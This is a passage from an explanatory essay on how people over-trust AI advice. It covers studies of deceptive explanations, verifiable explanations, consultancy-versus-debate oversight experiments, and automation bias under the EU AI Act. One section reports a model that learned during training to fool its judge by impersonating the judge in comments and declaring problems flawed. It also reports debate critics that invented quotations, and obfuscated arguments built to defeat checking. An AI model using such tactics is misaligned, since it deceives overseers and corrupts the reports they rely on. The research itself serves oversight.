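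In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of an AI's explanation separately from that of its verdict. They had 1,192 people rate statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true) before and after seeing the verdict. Half the verdicts were wrong, and only some participants saw explanations, which were written by the older model GPT-3. For news headlines, a wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. An explanation increased these effects by a further 0.32 and 0.72 points, so the verdict alone accounted for about 70% of each total change.

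Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They suggest that falsehoods may be more novel or emotional. A duller possibility is that people's first ratings were often roughly right, so honest explanations had less to change. (One of the trivia examples printed in the paper has its labels reversed: it treats as deceptive the explanation that an aircraft's "black box" is bright orange, which it is.)

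Deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines by 0.35 points less when the verdict didn't follow from the reasons given. People who scored well on a test of careful thinking were not noticeably better at resisting these explanations, and those who said they knew the topic were, if anything, more easily persuaded by explanations of false headlines.

Better models than GPT-3 haven't made truth reliably more persuasive. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with a model that argued for or against a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Across several leading models, the truth had no consistent advantage, and people rated the model as more informative when it argued for the conspiracy. However, arguing against the theory produced more of the large changes in belief, and later corrections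 reversed the harm from arguing for it. These were also whole conversations, which give a model more chances to persuade than a paragraph attached to an answer.

### Explanations for radiologists, and explanations with nothing in them

Spitzer and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each, with scans. One group worked without AI. Each of the others saw one of three GPT-4 outputs: a diagnosis with little or no reasoning, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a step-by-step explanation of one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no reasoning.

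Part of the step-by-step format's gain came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it worked step by step and 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis. When it gave a list, the first item was right in 65% of cases. The step-by-step format still did better after a statistical adjustment for these differences. But when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all the formats were equally right or wrong, they found no significant benefit.

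They conclude that seeing the reasoning helps doctors catch the model's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the lists. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30% of the time with a step-by-step explanation, between 25% and 31% of the time with a plain diagnosis, and between 63% and 80% of the time with a list. Each of these figures comes from seven cases or fewer. Errors in the explanation also didn't make radiologists less likely to follow a correct step-by-step diagnosis. They followed it 94% of the time when the explanation contained errors and 91% of the time when it didn't. They may have recognised the disease from the scan, but in that case they weren't relying on the explanation to judge whether the diagnosis was right.

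An explanation may raise confidence even when it has no real content. Researchers call an explanation *placebic* if it has the form of a reason but gives no information. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested written explanations of forecasts of a household's electricity use, with two language models standing in for human judges. The explanations were of a kind that had scored well for quality, but they raised the models' confidence without improving their accuracy on any of five tasks. A test with placebic text suggested that the presence of text mattered more than its content. When the forecasts were based on abnormal data, the explanations seemed to make it harder to recognise that the forecasts were unreliable. Because the judges were language models, these results are only weak evidence about human readers.

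Lukassen and colleagues cite 2025 work by Shymanski and colleagues in which users found empty, or "placebic", explanations as satisfying as useful ones. When participants in Kim and colleagues' study had no sources, they rated the justification for Theta's answers at 5.5 out of 7 whether the answers were right or wrong. A developer who chooses between explanations by asking users which they prefer could therefore choose an empty one.

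### When the reader can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that people can use them to verify the answer. Fok and Weld count decisions as improved only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. Suppose an AI says that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, a person must trust the AI, ignore it or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws the path, she can check whether it crosses a wall much faster than she could solve the maze.

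Even an AI that is usually wrong can be useful if people can check its answers. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a person who is right 80% of the time works with an AI that is right 10% of the time. If she can always tell when the AI is right, she accepts those answers and solves the rest herself, which raises her accuracy to 82% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8).

Most explanations don't give the reader enough information to check the AI's answer. When an AI highlights the praise at the start of a film review, the reader can see why it judged the review positive, but she has to read to the end to learn that the critic hated the film. No explanation can verify a prediction that a defendant will commit another crime, because the outcome depends partly on things that haven't happened yet.

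Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. By their count, the explanations let people verify the AI's answer in five, and in all five the person and the AI together beat either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three cases it also happened without explanations. The pattern is impressive, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they judged which explanations allowed verification. An experiment that varies how hard an explanation is to check is better evidence.

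*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies with a total of 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In some conditions, a highlighted line showed the AI's path through the maze, and it crossed a wall whenever the AI's answer was wrong. In small and medium mazes, the line made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In large mazes, which were hard to solve without help, people who saw the line accepted fewer wrong answers.

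In another study, some participants got the same path in words ("left, up, right, up..."). They accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the line, and an exploratory analysis found that they did no better than people with no explanation. The line and the words contained the same information, so the difference came from how much work it took to check the answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a choice, which depends on whether checking seems worth the effort.

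In the earlier example, an engineer skips a five-minute check because she puts the chance of an error at 1 in 200 (0.5%), and the check is worthwhile to her only above about 0.8%. Suppose an explanation points her to the one line of code that matters, which cuts the check to thirty seconds and her threshold to about 0.08%. She will then check even if the explanation also reads so well that she halves her estimate to 1 in 400 (0.25%). If the explanation reads well but the check still takes five minutes, she has even more reason to skip it.

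Errors are also easier to see in the mazes than in the fact-checking tasks. The researchers built their AI so that every wrong answer came with a path through a wall. ChatGPT's paragraph about Joe Torre contained no such visible error, so a reader had to look up his ranking to find the mistake, just as she would have without the paragraph. Contradictions and bad logic are easier to catch because an attentive reader can find them in the text itself, and people did resist explanations with those flaws somewhat more.

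Real oversight is rarely as simple as checking a maze. In one version of the experiment, the line turned blue where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. But a program that can recolour the line at a wall could also reject the answer without a person. Verifiable explanations are most useful where a person can recognise an error that software can't.

Checking what an explanation contains also won't reveal what it leaves out. Every finding in the paragraph about pneumonia was real, so the ward doctor could have confirmed them all and still given the wrong treatment. In a similar problem from Fok and Weld, an AI must say which of three exits has the shortest path. Seeing a path to one exit doesn't verify the answer, because another exit might be nearer. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit.

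Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists followed wrong advice most often when it came with a list of alternative diagnoses. The earlier argument about paths might suggest that such a list would help, because a diagnosis also has to beat its rivals. But the list gave its reasons in prose, which is harder to trace than a path, and Spitzer and colleagues suspect that five named diagnoses discourage doctors from thinking of a sixth. The doctor on the ward might have learned more from being told that nobody had recorded an examination of the patient's legs.

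## One adviser or two: consultancy and debate experiments

Unlike a lone adviser, an opponent who wins by exposing omissions has good reason to look for them. In 2018 the AI researchers Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed building this incentive into a training method they called *debate*. Two copies of a model argue for opposing answers, a person judges who won, and training rewards the winner. The method rests on the hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Experimenters usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge hears from one adviser.

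### How the two protocols test belief

A typical consultancy runs like this:

1. The judge sees a question with two possible answers, one right and one wrong.
2. The experimenter assigns the adviser one of the answers, and half the time it is the wrong one.
3. The adviser argues for that answer and the judge asks questions, usually for about three rounds.
4. The judge picks an answer or gives a probability for each.

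In a debate, two advisers are assigned opposite answers to defend. In each round, they write their arguments without seeing each other's, and they can reply in the next round. The judge reads the arguments and, in some versions, asks questions.

Assigning answers this way makes consultancy a clean test of credibility. By design, the adviser argues for the correct answer half the time, so its support for an answer is no evidence that the answer is right. A judge who knows the rules should start with 50% confidence in the adviser's answer and become more confident only if the arguments would have been harder to make for a wrong answer. If she believes every adviser, she will be right half the time.

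In a debate she can't believe both advisers, so credibility becomes comparative, as it does with two witnesses who contradict each other. Suppose the arguments really support odds of E in favour of answer A, and that fluent, confident writing leads the judge to multiply the odds for whichever side wrote it by some factor b. In consultancy, an adviser arguing for A leaves her with odds of b × E. In a debate she ends up with

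E × b_A / b_B.

If the arguments are worthless (E = 1) and b is 3, consultancy leaves her 75% confident in the adviser's answer. A debate between two equally fluent advisers leaves her at 50%, where she should be. But if b is 4 for one debater and 2 for the other, she will be 67% confident in the more fluent debater's answer. In this simple model, debate removes the undeserved confidence that both advisers would have gained, but not the difference between them.

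### Stories the judge has not read

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used people as advisers in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their 19 participants, mostly students from New York University's debating team, took turns as judges and debaters. The questions were about science-fiction stories that only the advisers could read. Advisers could quote from the story, and the software marked genuine quotations, but a round of debate revealed at most about 1.8% of the text.

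The judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability she finally assigned to the right answer and t is the number of times she asked for another round. A judge who stays at 50% loses one point, and one who assigns 90% to the right answer loses about 0.15. The formula rewards her for reporting the probabilities she believes, and the penalty for each round encourages her to stop when she expects to learn little more.

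In Michael and colleagues' study, judges were right after 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, although the debates were only about two thirds as long. The researchers added consultancy partway through, so the two conditions were not perfectly matched. Judges had probably had more practice by then, which should have favoured consultancy, if anything.

Judges made mistakes for different reasons in consultancy and debate. In 52% of the consultancies they got wrong, the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. In 46% of the debates they got wrong, the debater arguing for the right answer had missed an important argument or quotation. Michael and colleagues infer that more skilful advisers would make consultancy worse and debate better. But when they used GPT-4 for the advisers, they found no difference between the two protocols.

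Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, did find a difference between debate and consultancy with language models. They used similar stories and a newer version of GPT-4. For each argument, the model wrote sixteen drafts, and a model standing in for the judge chose the most persuasive. They held the total length to 900 words in both protocols, so any advantage for debate couldn't come just from giving judges more to read.

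| Judge | No adviser | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of all 161 cases in which a human judge chose the wrong answer. In 14% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge sided with the adviser despite seeing no plausible evidence. In 74%, the judge asked for the evidence that would have exposed the adviser but didn't get it. An adviser who shows no contrary evidence may be honest and have none, or dishonest and be hiding it, and the judge often can't tell which. Judges therefore erred mostly by believing too readily that the adviser had shown them all the relevant evidence.

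Most of the human judges who answered a survey said they relied mainly on the quotations. An experiment with an AI judge suggests they were right to. The AI judge was most accurate when advisers could only quote, less accurate when they could both quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. Human judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than those who only read the transcript.

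### Why persuasive advisers help in one protocol and hurt in the other

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the advisers were, mainly by changing the number of drafts. More persuasive consultants made an AI judge less accurate, while more persuasive debaters made it more accurate.

The formula explains part of this. Extra persuasiveness raises b, which pushes a consultancy judge further towards whichever answer the adviser is defending. In a debate it raises both b_A and b_B, and the effects cancel. That alone would leave the judge's accuracy unchanged, but accuracy rose. Debaters gained more from the extra drafts when they had the right answer, perhaps because the story contained better quotations for it. Consultants gained more when they had the wrong answer, and Khan and colleagues suggest this is because models trained on human feedback start out bad at defending falsehoods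 and so have more room to improve.

The researchers had human judges assess two weaker models but didn't repeat the full comparison with people. These models were less persuasive consultants and produced less accurate debates, as one would expect if the pattern holds for people too.

### Judges who already hold an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on a subject about which people already have opinions, unlike a story they have never seen. The judges were 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They assessed claims such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks. GPT-4o played the advisers and could cite reference sources. Each protocol was used in 448 sessions.

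After debates, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. After consultancies, it changed little, from 61.4% to 60.0%, but the consultant still influenced judges a great deal. Judges initially agreed with the consultant's assigned answer in half the sessions. Combining the figures that Rahman and colleagues report for each kind of session shows that judges finished on that answer in 73%, although it was right in 49%. They chose it 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong. Judges could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they accepted advice far too readily. How much of this was unreasonable depends on what they expected, since a judge who assumed that an AI adviser would try to be truthful had a sensible reason to lean towards its answer.

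Debate also improved the match between judges' confidence and their accuracy. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Stating 50% confidence every time would have scored 0.25, which is slightly worse than the debate score but better than the consultancy score.

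Debate's advantage over consultancy differed between groups of judges. Consultancy lowered the accuracy of mainstream judges from 63% to 56% and raised that of sceptics from 59% to 64%. Debate raised the accuracy of both groups by about seven points. Among sceptics, its final advantage over consultancy was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people with a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. The statements were about technologies few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the judges began with a false general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. Judges still became more confident after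 consultancy.

The 16-point rise is statistically significant, but the debate group had started ten points lower. When most people begin with the wrong answer, anything that makes them doubt it will move the group towards 50%. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people. With groups that small, the nine-point gap between the final scores could easily be chance, and so could the difference between 57.6% and 50%. The result agrees with Rahman and colleagues', but on its own it would be weak evidence that debate works.

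Groups of judges did better than individuals. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's votes and gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting judges discuss the debate before their votes were combined did not improve accuracy further.

Results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues also instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a true or a false belief about each topic before it judged. After the debates, its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with true beliefs and fell from 13% to 8% with false ones. The same arguments seem to have strengthened whichever belief it had, although a model told to play a sceptic may just have kept playing that role.

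### When the adviser chooses its own answer

According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person who asks one model a question and decides whether to accept the reply is in much the same position as a consultancy judge. But in consultancy the adviser is told to defend a wrong answer half the time, and developers don't instruct their chatbots to do that. In *open consultancy*, which the AI-safety researcher Fabien Roger described in 2024, the adviser argues for the answer it chose. This is closer to ordinary use and much harder for any other protocol to outperform.

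In Rahman and colleagues' consultancies, a coin toss decided whether the adviser argued for the right answer. Judges accepted 84% of right answers and rejected 37% of wrong ones, so they were about 60% accurate, ten points better than if they had accepted everything. If they kept the same rates with an adviser that chose its own answers and was right 75% of the time, their accuracy would be 0.75 × 84% + 0.25 × 37%, or about 72%, and they would do better by accepting everything. Blind trust performs poorly when a coin toss picks the answer, but it gets harder to outscore as models improve.

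*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared both kinds of consultancy with debate, using AI judges on nine sets of questions that included mathematics, logic and science. Debate beat consultancy with assigned answers on every kind of task, though the researchers suspect that this form of consultancy was an easy baseline to beat. When the judge could see everything the debaters could, debate gave little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

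In Kenton and colleagues' open consultancies, judges were equally convinced whether the adviser had chosen the right answer or the wrong one, so any accuracy they had came from the adviser. When the researchers added an opponent to argue against the answer the adviser would have chosen, judges did slightly worse if that answer was right and much better if it was wrong.

Whether that trade is worth making depends on how often the adviser is right. Suppose an opponent causes the judge to reject an additional 5% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. If the adviser is right 75% of the time, accuracy rises by about six percentage points (0.25 × 40 − 0.75 × 5), but if it is right 95% of the time, accuracy falls by nearly three. The opponent could still be worth having if accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one.

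### Deferring when unsure

People who work freely with a model can also score well without overseeing it. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could chat with a language model answered hard questions better than either people or the model did alone. The participants appeared to have learned to question the model and catch its mistakes.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the transcripts and suggest a more mundane explanation. On a test of factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages on average (4.5) than those who answered incorrectly (5.6). Accuracy was highest among people who asked it nothing further. This would make sense if people answered the questions they knew and otherwise accepted the model's answer.

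A person who answers the questions she knows and defers to the model on the rest can outscore both the model and herself working alone. Suppose she knows 40% of the answers on a four-choice test and guesses the rest, which gives her 55% on her own. The model gets 70% right, including 70% of the questions she doesn't know. Together they will score 82%, without her examining any arguments. If the questions are harder, so that she knows only 5% of the answers, and the model gets 95% right, the pair will score 95.25%. She corrects the model only on questions she could already answer, and soon there will be almost none of those.

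The transcripts don't prove that people did this, because hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, which would produce the same pattern. In Bowman's other task, on long stories that people had no time to read, conversation length made no difference. But people had little knowledge of their own to use in that task, so the strategy wouldn't have helped them.

Recchia and colleagues then ran a preliminary experiment in which 192 people could chat with GPT-3.5 about difficult two-choice questions. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who chatted with it scored 69%, and those who also read a short argument for each answer scored 73%. The difference between 73% and 75% isn't statistically reliable, so people who read both arguments may have been as accurate as the model alone, but there is no sign that they were more accurate.

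### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

Those people had little time and nothing but the model to consult. For their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 British freelancers, paid them better, and gave each 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. GPT-4 had answered three quarters of them correctly. Participants knew that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

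For each question, participants first estimated how likely each of two answers was to be correct. They read GPT-4's answer and revised their estimate, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI tools and gave a final estimate. Half of them also got six suggestions from GPT-4 for checking that answer.

The group with suggestions finished with 73% accuracy, and the group without them with 74%. Each participant spent about 16 hours researching the 48 questions. Accepting GPT-4's answer every time, without doing any research, would have given 75%.

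Participants had some sense of when GPT-4 was wrong, because they moved less strongly towards its wrong answers than its right ones. But in both groups, their average confidence in its wrong answers rose when they read them and rose again after the research that was meant to test them. One participant, unable to settle a legal question, wrote "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". That is a sound way to choose an answer when the system is usually right, but it doesn't explain why looking for errors and failing to understand the subject should make anybody more confident.

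Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias. Some increase in confidence could be reasonable, because a search that finds no contradiction is weak evidence that there is none. Suppose research turns up an apparent contradiction for 20% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. A participant who is 75% confident and finds nothing should become about 78% confident, while one who finds a contradiction should drop to about 43%. Average confidence in the wrong answers should then fall to 71%. It rose instead, so participants probably gave too much weight to finding nothing, or to finding support for some minor claim in the answer. Alternatively, the websites may have been misleading in the same way as GPT-4, which had learned from similar text. GPT-4 got only twelve of the experiment's questions wrong, so a few such cases could have affected the result.

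Experts thought that only 39% of the suggestions for checking the twelve wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. Many suggestions would also have taken far longer than 20 minutes to follow up. Participants who worked through them could therefore confirm several true points but miss the one that determined whether the answer was right.

The study tested lay people on specialist subjects, and a surgeon would presumably have caught more of the surgical errors. Recchia and colleagues also stress that their methods were simple and that debate over several rounds might do better. But they knew of no published test, with human judges and a leading model as the adviser, in which any such protocol beat open consultancy.

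### Debate as a source of training labels

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate beat open consultancy when the judges were AI models. They tested whether a weaker model can label a stronger model's answers as right or wrong, so that developers could use the labels for training. The strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle. In consultancy, it then defended the solution. In debate, a critic with no assigned side also said whether it agreed. The judge saw the whole problem.

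Debate improved the labels for three of the five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. Judges improved mostly by accepting fewer wrong solutions, whereas the proposer's defence on its own had made them more likely to accept solutions in general. The critic's opening statement provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal changed almost nothing.

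For the other two pairs, debate made no difference. Their critics were no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so the judge had nothing to gain by listening. Their judges also checked less for themselves. In the correct verdicts that the researchers examined, gpt-oss-20B as judge had worked through the problem itself at least two thirds of the time in consultancies, but less than a third of the time when there was a critic. Elasky and colleagues say such judges treated the critic's view as testimony to summarise, while the successful judges treated it as a claim to verify. Because the critic's skill and the judge's checking went together in all five pairs, it is hard to know which mattered more.

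Better labels don't necessarily produce better models, because a model can learn during training to exploit the judge's remaining mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge never saw the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure the results.

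With no critic, the model learned to deceive the judge. It used authoritative language, declared problems flawed, and inserted comments that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge's approval kept rising while the model's accuracy fell.

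In the debate version, a second copy of the model criticised each solution and earned whatever share of the judge's votes the solution lost. The judge stayed accurate for much longer than without a critic. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. It also stayed near its peak, which is more useful because developers who lack the correct answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall and wouldn't know when to stop training.

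In early debates without a word limit, however, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but also stopped the critic from explaining a subtle error properly. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic began to bluff by inventing quotations from the solution and writing in capitals, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the first model reply made the judge more accurate again, though that model also responded with capitals and accusations.

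### Whether debate removes the excess or moves it

When b_B grew much larger than b_A, as with the critic that won by writing at length, the judge's excess belief shifted from the solution to the critic. Debate reduces credibility excess when the advisers are about equally good at winning undeserved belief and at least one of them can produce evidence the judge can check. When one adviser argues better, some of the excess moves to that adviser. Word limits and using two copies of the same model help keep the advisers equal, but their roles may still be unequal because finding fault with a proof is a different task from writing one.

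The judges' remaining miscalibration also differed between studies. Khan and colleagues' human judges were slightly underconfident after debates, while Rahman and colleagues' were still overconfident, especially when they felt most sure. Khan's judges answered questions about a story, which had definite answers, and saw verified quotations from the text. Rahman's judges weighed scientific claims on which they already had views.

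Hiding a story from the judge is also an odd stand-in for a gap in expertise. The judge lacks a few facts, which a good quotation can supply, whereas a patient who doesn't know surgery lacks years of training and might get little from a textbook quotation. Khan and colleagues accept that if quotations couldn't be verified, a debater with the wrong answer could simply invent a different story. The smaller and more mixed results where nothing is hidden suggest that some of debate's success came from giving judges evidence rather than helping them reason.

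None of the human judges in these experiments was an expert in the subject, and most of the advisers were models from 2023 and 2024. Today's models argue better, which should make a single adviser more dangerous and debate more useful if the pattern that Khan and colleagues found continues. But that pattern came from stories in which quotations better supported the right answer. On other subjects, a more capable model might make the wrong answer just as easy to defend.

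A debater could defend a false conclusion with an argument too complicated for the judge to check fully. Suppose the argument has 200 plausible steps, one of which is wrong. The opponent may be fairly sure that the conclusion is false but unable to find the bad step. If the judge checks five steps at random, she has a 2.5% chance of finding it. The honest debater can tell her only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument. Researchers call these *obfuscated arguments*. Elasky and colleagues mention a newer form of debate, designed in 2025 to make such arguments less effective, but they did not test it. Their own tasks were programs and puzzles, where one counterexample can settle the question.

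## Ways of bringing belief back to the evidence

An overseer who believes a fluent system too much can try to correct her own judgment. The system's designers can change what she sees alongside its answers. Her employer can also require checks before she accepts an answer, using checks whose results don't depend on how much she believes the system.

Any of these methods could make an overseer more suspicious of every answer without making her better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a stern warning has this effect on the overseer who accepted 882 of a model's 900 right answers and 80 of its 100 wrong ones. If her criterion for accepting an answer rises by one unit on the bell-curve scale, she will accept about 769 right answers and 44 wrong ones. She will catch about 36 more errors but reject about 113 more right answers. The change is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong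 answer does more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

### Correcting one's own judgment

Fricker's remedy for prejudice is a virtue she calls *testimonial justice*. In *Becoming Less Unreasonable*, Alfano (2015) explains that it has a naive form and a corrective one. A person with the naive form has no prejudices to begin with, while a person with the corrective form suspects that she has some and raises her estimate of a speaker's credibility to what it would be without them. An overseer who gives a machine too much credibility would have to lower her estimate instead.

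Sherman (2016), in *There's No Justice*, argues that pursuing this virtue is not the solution. As Alfano presents the objection, people nearly always think their current degree of belief is reasonable, since otherwise they would already have changed it. Someone who suspects she has a hidden bias still can't tell when it is affecting her or how far to adjust. Alfano adds that people who adjust an estimate from a starting point usually stop too soon.

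An overseer of AI could also overcorrect. Suppose that polished prose usually leads her to multiply her odds by four, as in the earlier example, so that she puts 97% confidence in a model that is right 90% of the time. If she knows this, she can divide her odds by four and get back to 90%. But if the prose didn't sway her that day, the same correction takes her from 90% to 69%, a credibility deficit of 21 points. She can't easily tell by introspection which case she is in.

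Knowing about a bias doesn't necessarily remove it, either. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fricker thinks that stereotypes can influence people through images that persist after they have rejected the corresponding belief, as with a feminist who still reacts badly to female politicians. An overseer may likewise know that language models write smoothly about everything and still find a smooth paragraph convincing. Fricker thinks this kind of conflict can be useful, because a person who notices that her reactions contradict her beliefs has a reason to examine both.

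Sherman's objection is weaker when people are judging machines, because an employer can measure how often a machine is right. Suppose a hospital picks 100 of a system's diagnoses at random, has specialists check them and finds ten wrong. The true error rate is then probably between 5% and 18%, so a doctor who was 97% confident in the system's diagnoses learns roughly how much to lower her confidence. She still can't tell from the audit which diagnoses to doubt. If each check takes half an hour, the audit takes fifty hours of specialists' time, and it has to be repeated when the system changes. Outcome feedback has a similar use, though Jones and colleagues' participants continued to trust a bad adviser too much even when they received it.

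Alfano suggests that people change their surroundings instead of constantly watching for their own biases, for example by asking a friend to confront them. In *Silence and Institutional Prejudice*, Fricker argues that police forces, juries and complaints panels need the virtue as well as individuals. For AI oversight, it seems better to put the burden on institutions. A hospital, unlike a doctor on a night shift, chooses the system, decides how much time doctors have, and can find out the error rate.

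### Warnings and the EU's Article 14

Employers often rely on training and warnings, which leave overseers to do the correcting. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' ChatGPT trial had all completed 20 hours of AI training and still did worse when the advice contained errors. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Spearing and colleagues in which warnings lowered people's general trust in an AI system but didn't reduce their reliance on particular misleading articles.

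European law nevertheless relies a good deal on overseers' awareness. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on it, a tendency the law calls automation bias.

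Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They find several problems with it:

- The duty to make overseers aware falls on the *provider*, the company that develops the system, but automation bias also depends on the organisation that uses it. The Act does require that organisation, the *deployer*, to choose competent overseers.
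- A regulator would struggle to prove that automation bias had occurred, because that means knowing what an unbiased overseer would have decided.
- A design that encourages automation bias doesn't make a system high-risk in law. The classification depends on what the system is for.

"Automation Bias in the AI Act" proposes that the technical standards for the EU AI Act refer to current research on automation bias. It also asks whether the law should regulate the bias itself instead of only requiring awareness of it.

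Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, partly because the technical standards were late. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses in areas such as education, asylum and criminal justice, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under EU safety law, which include many medical devices. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also softened a general duty on companies, which must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure it.

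The requirement to explain a system's limitations may be more useful than the requirement to warn about bias. A doctor who learns only that people tend to overrely on machines has no reason to doubt one diagnosis more than another. But if she spends a few seconds reading that the system correctly reads 95% of all chest X-rays but only 80% of those from surgical patients, she knows to check the surgical patients' X-rays more carefully.

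Article 14 also requires two competent people to separately confirm any identification made by a system that recognizes people remotely by their faces or other physical traits before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control. If each person would accept 80% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will accept 64%. If they are both fooled by the same matches, the second check adds only delay. In Skitka's flight experiment, a second crew member made no significant difference.

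### Confidence signals and thinking first

In a later trial with 72 physicians, Qazi and colleagues tested two additions to what the doctor sees. One is an *accuracy anchor*, a figure for how often the model is right in general. The other is a colour that shows how much confidence the particular recommendation deserves.

The anchor can correct only a doctor's average level of belief, and only if her cases resemble those behind the figure. The colour could help her tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 200 are wrong. It marks 750 answers green, including 75 wrong ones, and 250 red, including 125 wrong ones. A doctor who has time to check a quarter of the answers will find 125 errors if she checks the red ones and about 50 if she picks at random. But she may stop reading the green ones, which still contain 75 errors.

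How well this works depends on where the colours come from. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, the models' own probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.75, so colours based on them would help but also mark many wrong answers green. Wording that matches the model's confidence conveys much the same information.

*Cognitive forcing* makes people think before they can accept the AI's answer, for instance by having them commit to their own answer first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in 2021 that it reduced overreliance more than explanations alone, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*.

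An answer that a reviewer forms before seeing the system's is useful because it is independent. Suppose a doctor is right on 75% of yes-or-no questions and the system on 90%, and that their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 questions, they will disagree on 300, including 75 of the 100 that the system gets wrong. If she reads the system's answer before forming her own, she may be swayed by it, and the disagreements that would have exposed its errors may disappear.

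She then has to decide how to resolve the disagreements. The system is right in 225 of the 300, so overruling it every time would be a mistake, and she needs a further test or a colleague's opinion. Jones and colleagues' participants had also answered every question before they talked to the adviser, and most of them still gave way to the adviser. The method also takes extra work, because the overseer does the task herself before she looks at the system's answer. A doctor who examines the patient before reading the system's paragraph loses a few minutes and may notice the swollen calf, but an engineer who had to write each change herself before reviewing the AI's version would have no reason to use the AI.

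### A gauge of verified claims

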